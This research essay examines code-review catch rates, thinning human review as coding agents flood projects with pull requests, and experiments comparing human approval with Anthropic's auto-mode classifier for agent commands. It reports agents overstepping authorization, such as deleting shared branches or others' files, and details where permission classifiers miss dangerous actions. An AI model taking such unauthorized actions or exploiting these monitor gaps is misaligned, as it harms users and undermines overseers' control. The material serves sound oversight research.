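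These reviewers had a short task and no queue of other reviews, and Braz and colleagues excluded people who had skimmed the code. The experiment is therefore a fair approximation of the careful-reviewer baseline, except that the participants didn't know the program and had nothing at stake.

After the first review, the researchers told all the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 80 who had missed it, 60 still did not find it. Tiredness or a strict criterion can hardly explain most of those misses, since the reviewers now knew that something was wrong. They apparently lacked the sensitivity to recognise the flaw, so a shorter queue would not have helped much.

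Instructions can make a large difference with other flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people code with two weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and unsafe encryption. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities as those given no special instructions. (If "eight times" refers to odds, the catch rate rose by less. In the 2021 paper, the odds of finding SQL injection were seven times as high, but the catch rate was only about three times as high, at 65% against 21%.) A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

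The same reviewer, with the same code and the same amount of time, can set quite different baselines depending on the instructions. A company that compares an automated security check with people doing a general review gives the automated check an advantage, unless its own reviewers also get no reminder to look for security problems.

Experience does not reliably predict who will review well. In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and Braz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that security review is not very effective. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they reported a suspicion (their criterion),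 as well as in how well they could recognise a flaw.

### Adding more reviewers

If one careful reviewer misses too much, a team can ask several people to review the same code separately and act on anything that any of them finds. When each has a catch rate of c and their misses are independent, n reviewers together catch

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

of the flaws. With the 65% that Braz and colleagues measured for SQL injection, two reviewers catch 88% and three catch 96%. With the 21% for the negative number, three catch only 51%, and it takes ten to reach 90%.

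Real code contains both easy and hard flaws. If half are like the SQL injection and half like the negative number, one reviewer catches 43% on average. Putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer, as the last column of the table shows.

| Reviewers | SQL injection | Negative number | Half of each | Formula applied to the 43% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 21% | 43% | 43% |
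| 2 | 88% | 38% | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 51% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 85% | 94% |

Together, five reviewers miss 15% of the flaws, more than twice the 6% that the formula predicts from the average. The first few reviewers find most of the easy flaws, leaving mostly hard ones for the rest. After three reviewers, 92% of the remaining flaws are of the negative-number kind, which most people don't notice.

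Even the "half of each" column assumes that the reviewers are strangers picked at random. Colleagues who learned from the same people and work on the same system probably miss more of the same flaws. If nobody on the team can recognise a quarter of the flaws, the team's catch rate cannot exceed 75%, no matter how many members review the code.

Repeated reviews by the same AI model can all miss the same bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude reliably found textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early. But one function had a bug in its method for estimating a rate between known values, and all five runs missed it. They instead questioned whether the data were in order and declared the code correct. Applying the formula to Claude's success rate on the textbook bugs would have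 made it almost certain that at least one of the five runs would find this bug. A further test used four models from three families, and detection still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the function. Newer models may well find these bugs, but several runs of one model are still likely to miss some of the same ones.

The gain from adding people to human review teams has sometimes been hard to detect. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers that varied the size of inspection teams and the number of sessions. Neither significantly changed the defect detection rate, though some combinations made inspections take much longer. One possible reason is that reviewers found many of the same defects. But results also varied so much between inspections that the experiment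 could have missed a moderate benefit.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of harmless changes and their mistakes are independent, at least one of three reviewers will object to 14% of harmless changes. More reviewers also take more working time. Three people each reading a 400-line change at 200 lines an hour need six hours in total.

### What else reviewers do

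Finding defects is only one purpose of review. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code, and 39% named improvements such as making code more readable or consistent. The researchers also sorted 570 review comments. Only 14% were about defects, mostly small logic errors, and five comments concerned security. Another 29% suggested improvements that did not affect whether the code worked.

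The 14% is a share of comments, so it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. A reviewer who found every defect in nearly perfect code would still comment mostly on style. However, some of the Microsoft developers complained that colleagues commented on formatting and overlooked serious problems. Mantyla and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects that code reviews find, and they caution that even a full account of those defects gives only a partial picture of the benefits of review.

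Code review also helps people learn. All but one of the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned this benefit. Reviewers get to know parts of the system they didn't write, and authors pick up better techniques. Managers valued that nobody could change the code without colleagues knowing.

This knowledge probably helps reviewers catch more defects later. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to pick up subtle defects. If a team hands its pull request reviews to an automated check, its members may gradually lose the familiarity that made them good reviewers. Comparing catch rates on the day of the switch would miss that loss. Automating approval prompts carries less of this risk, because people learn little about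 a system by repeatedly approving commands such as "npm test".

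## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the pull requests

Coding agents write code faster than people can carefully review it, so a team whose agents double its output has to spend twice as many hours on review or read less of each change. Several groups of researchers reported in 2026 that people were commenting on a smaller share of changes and that some had come to approve agents' work more readily, though the results depend a good deal on how the researchers counted.

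### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, and gave them a year to do it. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

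The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-authored. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests from before the change and to the 310 that replaced them.

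| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, even though there was far more code to review. The number that reviewer approved without a comment roughly doubled, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

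The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, the speed recommended for careful review, reading the average developer's monthly output would have taken 26 hours in early 2025 and 63 hours in April 2026. Not every line needs that much attention, but few companies could spare the extra reviewer time.

This company dealt with its review queue partly by letting some changes bypass it. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure later fell, but among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth still took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. He and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to changes that bypassed this kind of review, some through an automatic approval system that the company introduced late in the period.

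### What the study can attribute to AI

To estimate the effect of AI on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person started using AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times. It controls for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected the whole company at once.

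By this method, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the doubling occurred among both AI users and non-users, so the method cannot show how much of it came from AI.

The figures on review have no comparison group, because everyone got automated reviewers at about the same time, whether or not a pull request's author used AI. The fall in human review is therefore only a before-and-after observation at one company. Rising volume is the obvious explanation, but the company also reorganised its review process, possibly for reasons unrelated to volume.

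AI authorship by itself does not seem to have made reviewers careless. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Review apparently became thinner for human-written changes too.

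### What reverts miss

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. They might have risen if reviewers had let many more bugs through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were busier in general.

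These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret them. They reveal much less about the catch rate. Let b be the share of pull requests with a defect, c the catch rate, and v the share of missed defects that someone later notices and reverts. The share of all submitted pull requests that end in a revert is then

b(1 − c)v.

Suppose 10% of pull requests have a defect, reviewers catch 60% of those defects, and developers later revert a quarter of the ones reviewers miss. The revert rate is 1%. If the catch rate drops to 20%, reviewers miss twice the share of defects. The revert rate will still be 1% if the agents' code has become half as likely to contain a defect, or if developers revert only an eighth of the defects reviewers miss.

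Either could have happened at this company. Coding models improved greatly during the period, and people who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice problems. Developers with agents may also prefer to ask for a quick fix rather than revert the change. The catch rate in the formula covers both human and automated reviewers, so the AI tools may have caught some of the problems that people no longer caught.

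Some defects cause no trouble until long after the merge. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers missed the flaw that let employees buy a negative number of holidays. That flaw would cause no error message and prompt no revert until somebody exploited it.

### Reviewers who became more approving

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed individual reviewers to see whether their reviewing changed with experience. Their data came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They selected 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests during seven months of 2025. The 400 wrote 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 per person.

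The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. It increased for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. When the researchers instead divided reviewers' histories into ten stages, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections.

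Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last. The drop was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rate had risen. Those whose rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

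Greater leniency about all code doesn't seem to explain why reviewers approved more of the agents' work, because approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025 the approval rate was 30.7% for agents and 37.8% for people. By July the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. The rate for people had fallen to 29.1% in June and was lower still in July, when there were few reviews.

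This control is useful but rough. It compares monthly totals because too few reviewers had enough data to show how the same person treated both kinds of work over time. The human-written changes may also have become harder to approve, if developers had started giving their routine tasks to agents.

### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. The first is justified trust. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound and adjusted their standards. The second is workload, since a reviewer with a growing backlog may approve doubtful cases. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which would fit a longer queue. The third is habituation, in which people look less closely after many uneventful reviews, much as they take in less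 of a security warning they have already seen.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly. However, the number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to find, so if the code had improved, reviewers who read every line would also approve more and comment less.

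Their other checks narrow the possibilities without settling the matter:

- **Experience or date.** In separate analyses for each reviewer, approval tended to rise with the number of earlier reviews and hardly at all with the date. But both increase together for any one person, and 17 reviews are not many with which to separate them.
- **One agent or several.** Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, three of the main coding agents. An improvement in just one agent would not explain that. All of them received updates during 2025, though.
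- **Size.** The median pull request did not shrink, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller changes. A change of the same size could still be better written.

Without a measure of code quality, a rise in the approval rate could reflect either better code or less careful review. Suppose 78% of the agents' pull requests have a problem that should hold up approval, and reviewers catch 90% of those and approve all the others. They will then approve 30% of the total. That rate would rise to 37% if the share with a problem fell to 70% and reviewers stayed just as careful. It would rise by the same amount if the code stayed the same but reviewers caught only 81% of the pull requests with a problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if the agents improved, it was rational to approve more of their work.

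A follow-up paper slightly weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 inline comments from the same set of reviewers. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first stage and 17.5 in the last, and comments referred to specific code and asked for action about as often in the last stage as in the first. Habituation might have made them shorter and vaguer. But a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to analyse, so the comments may come mostly from the occasions when reviewers were still paying attention.

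### Do agents' pull requests get less review?

Published findings on how often people review agents' work at all range from hardly ever to as often as they review other people's work.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap. Among merged pull requests that people had opened with AI help, 79% had no review or comment from anyone except the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of those opened without AI help in the same projects. Gao and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted changes were often easy tasks, which may have needed less discussion.

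The same researchers found the opposite for pull requests that an agent had opened under its own account, of which only 1.3% closed without a human comment. Part of the difference is probably due to how reviews are counted. If a developer has an agent write code, reads it and then opens the pull request, that reading doesn't count as a review because the developer is the author, whereas the same developer's comments do count if the agent opens it.

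The share of agent-written pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on which projects are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had received no review. Among projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the data, 28.9% of the agent-written ones had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. Many of these reviews came from AI tools alone. The paper's counts imply that people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each, 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

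The content of those reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code or only seen an error message.

Even with the same projects and the same definition of a review, the result can depend on how researchers average the data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive a human review than those without. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

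If one developer submits 100 AI-assisted pull requests and colleagues review 60% of them, while ten other developers submit ten each and colleagues review 80%, the review rate is 70% when every pull request counts equally and 78% when every developer does. If colleagues review 80% of pull requests made without AI, the gap is ten points when counting by pull request and two when counting by developer. The average over developers better describes how reviewers treat a typical AI user, but the average over pull requests is the relevant one for measuring how much unreviewed code enters a project, because a bug does the same damage whoever submitted it.

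Bodkin and colleagues also counted human comments per thousand lines of code in the pull requests that people did review. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, this rate fell to 36% of its original level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that person's work as before, the rate would have fallen to 35%. As at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers may have kept writing about as many comments while the amount of code grew.

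### Changes over time

Human review of agent-written pull requests has recently become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human-written pull requests. They describe this as the opposite of the weakening oversight reported in *Habituation at the Gate*.

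The two findings are compatible, however. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a pull request, and Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided. A project could start to review everything its agents submit and then approve most of it after a glance. The studies' periods also differ, since the approval data end about when the fall in unreviewed pull requests begins.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results are fragile. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests in their data, the only person who looked at the pull request was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. For a human baseline, how to count the developer should depend on what the developer did. A person who asked for a feature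 and then read the code closely has provided some oversight, though probably with the same blind spots that shaped the request.

Automated reviewers may add to the work of the people who maintain a project. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. Compared with maintainers who had not yet adopted it, they handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. The tool appears to have attracted more submissions. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and then fell back, while those from automated accounts kept rising.

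More comments on a pull request may suggest that review does not always become less thorough as volume grows, but they do not prove that a person read the code more closely. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

### What reviewers report

Reviewers often say they are reading less thoroughly than they would like. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% of those asked said they now did a less thorough review than they wanted more often, while 19% said they did so less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

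Using AI to review code did not clearly help developers keep up. Those who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble, perhaps because the people with the longest queues turned to AI for help. Of those who used it, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

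These opinions come from the roughly 9% of invited developers who answered, and people who struggle with review may have been more likely to respond. Someone who feels less thorough may still catch the important problems. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as the design and purpose of a change. That could make them better at spotting unnecessary features but worse at spotting errors such as a wrong condition, and a single catch rate would not show the difference.

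Reviewers also choose where to put their effort. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that few would reject a pull request just because AI had written it. They were more willing to review one that was limited in scope, came with evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who could answer questions and maintain the code. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it makes the depth of review vary from one change to the next. Some AI-written code evidently gets more discussion than usual. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

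### From less scrutiny to a lower catch rate

At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that people reviewed fell, and so did the share they commented on. Reviewers probably caught a smaller share of defects too, but the size of the drop depends on whether those who approved without commenting had read the changes. Suppose anyone who properly reads a change catches 60% of its defects, and defects are spread evenly over all pull requests. If everyone who approved without commenting had read the change, human reviewers would have caught 53% of defects before the rise in volume and 41% after it. If none of them had, the figures would be 23% and 13%.

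The assumption that defects are spread evenly could be wrong too. A company's losses would be much smaller than these figures if it let only its safest changes skip human review, and larger if it chose badly. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

None of these studies used planted defects, so they can't provide the missing catch rate. Braz and colleagues did plant flaws, but their reviewers had a single short task and no queue. Reviewers in the 2026 studies worked through a queue, but nobody knew which of their pull requests were defective. A company that uses the 65% catch rate for SQL injection from the Braz experiment as its actual-reviewer baseline is therefore assuming that a heavy workload makes no difference. If it instead picks a much lower number because approvals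 have risen, it is assuming that the code has not improved.

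## How well developers check an agent's actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which testers answered approval prompts throughout a coding session, one of which showed a planted dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier that now decides for most Claude Code users blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands they see when they are answering routine prompts and have no particular reason to expect danger, but weak evidence of how well the same people would do if they were looking for it.

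### The classifier and its 17% miss rate

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it exempted some of the agent's actions from checks by a classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no verdict. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding.

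Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Without the output, though, the classifier can't check some actions. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, it can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

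To measure false alarms, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. To measure misses, it used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, one agent deleted branches from a shared server after a request to clean up old branches. The first stage missed 6.6% of the 52, and the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless actions but adds about five misses among the 52 overeager ones.

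Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also unusual because Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The user knows better than any classifier what the request meant, which gives some support to Anthropic's concession that auto mode was arguably a step back for people who check every action carefully.

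### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default on four of its plans in August and on every plan in a later release, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

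The testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
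| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a sample this large, chance alone can't explain the low human catch rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone would have stopped, an increase of about half a percentage point, and the testers would have had to keep answering every prompt.

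People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Apparently people and the classifier missed some of the same commands, much as human code reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws. These testers caught few commands of any kind, so more attentive people might have caught more of those the classifier missed.

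### How little the decline within a session explains

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. People's rate fell by more than two thirds, a much steeper relative decline than in most laboratory studies of vigilance, and readers could easily conclude that tiredness or boredom explains why people did so badly.

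The decline in the testers' catch rate explains little of the gap between them and the classifier. If they had caught 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught 179 instead of 143, a gain of 36. The classifier caught 794 more than they did. Preventing the whole decline would have closed less than 5% of that gap, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands from the beginning.

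The testers may have expected harmless prompts from the start, and shorter sessions would do little to change that. Some may also have read the command without understanding it.

Individual testers may not have gotten worse. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose six in ten testers are careful and four are hasty, and that throughout the session the careful ones catch 25% of dangerous commands and the hasty ones catch 5%. Early in the session, the group catches 17%. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appears, the late catch rate is 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive.

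### Could developers do better on their own projects?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of a production database. A developer who does that on a real project may lose a week's work or a job. The practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said their permission decisions depended partly on where the agent was running, so some testers may have approved commands they would have refused at work.

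The testers' expertise is uncertain too. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text of its post but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in August 2026. A developer should recognise a destructive shell command more readily than someone who mainly tests finished software.

Other features of the design should have helped the testers. They knew they were being tested, and Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, whereas a real mistake may look routine. The lack of stakes probably matters more, but nobody has measured either effect.

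The experiment also had no group of careful reviewers. Anthropic could have told some testers to look for dangerous commands, or given them only five prompts and plenty of time. In the code review experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, simply asking reviewers to focus on security greatly increased detection. A similar request might have raised the 13.6% considerably, and the size of the increase would have shown how much of the problem comes from inattention and how much from lack of knowledge.

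Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 0.1% of the harmless commands, their 13.6% catch rate implies a d′ of 2, which means they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones fairly well but rarely refused anything. If they refused 10% of the harmless commands, their d′ was only 0.2 and their refusals were little better than random. A penalty for approving dangerous commands might help in the first case, but in the second the testers would need training or clearer prompts.

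The classifier's false-alarm rate in the experiment is also missing. The 0.4% rate from March came from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees. One customer, Gusto, found a classifier refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a typical session sends 26 actions to the classifier and each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of sessions will include a refusal even if no agent attempts anything dangerous.

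Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. Auto mode lets people leave the agent running for longer, and among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use it merge or submit about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic did publish the head-to-head counts, so readers can check the arithmetic. Willison accepted that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but he pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He asked for independent confirmation of the post's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

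### Experiments in which people knew they were reviewing

Two independent experiments in 2026 recorded catch rates and false-alarm rates. Neither used Anthropic's commands, but both asked people to judge an agent's actions as their main task.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, such as handling email and booking travel, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and refused 5.9% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

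Some of the overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The 34 blocked 68% of the other overreaching actions.

Another 44 participants had help from a model that allowed eight actions by itself and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants stopped only 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than when people judged every action without the model. Even a very good automated check adds little protection if the reviewer approves nearly half of the overreach it flags.

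Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the prompt showed. Some of their unsafe requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request is unsafe only because of what the file contains.

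Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with 20 people using each of four designs. The d′ values in the table come from the pooled rates for each design.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
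| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People with more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but the rise in d′ indicates that they also became better at telling the two apart. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, though Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect on unsafe approvals.

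The 76% is the closest of these figures to a careful-reviewer baseline, and it is still below the 89% Anthropic reports for its classifier. The comparison is unfair to the people because their task included violations spread over as many as 12 steps, while the classifier had to recognise commands that were dangerous on their face. But other conditions favoured the people. Half of the requests were unsafe and 39% of Yan's were overreach, so the low-prevalence effect could hardly have played a part. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours.

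People who make an effort to check can also miss many problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent on tasks that contained silent defects, such as a billing total that treated refunds wrongly. In 65 of 71 attempts they made at least one check beyond the one the study required, but they resolved only 27.8% of the defects in a first round of tasks and 51.4% in a second. They were judging finished work rather than commands, so the figures are more comparable to those for code review, but they are still a reason not to assume that anyone who checks will catch most problems.

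### The classifier on ambiguous requests

A classifier's catch rate depends just as much on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode soon after its release on 128 operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. A user might ask an agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. More than a third of the agents' 253 actions never reached the classifier, mostly because they were edits to files inside the project. The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

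In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. These are too few cases to show whether the classifier had improved since the spring.

Most of the errors were due to missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by all three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files, Claude Code's classifier missed only 8% of the out-of-scope actions. Codex's check still missed 20% to 26%, and the check in Qwen Code, the third product, missed 20%.

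| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | 83% | 0.4%, on ordinary employee sessions |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers, August | 89% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous tasks, April | 30% | 32% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November | 46% | 37% |
| The November tasks with the rule stated | 92% | 2% |

Results for OpenAI's equivalent for Codex vary even more. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, while Yang and colleagues found that a later version missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions on the ambiguous tasks. OpenAI did not compare the reviewer with people on dangerous actions. To measure false alarms, it ran the reviewer on requests that its employees had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This measures agreement with those employees and treats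 every approval they gave as correct.

None of this contradicts the August experiment, because the tasks were different, as Ji and colleagues say of the earlier 17%. But a careful user should have the greatest advantage on the ambiguous tasks. The person who asked for the clean-up probably knows which files belong to a colleague, even without having said so. It is unclear whether that person would notice the problem in a prompt that shows only a command and a list of file names. Testing people and the classifier on the same ambiguous requests would settle this.

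### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was graded 7 or above, a range that includes deleting rows from a production database.

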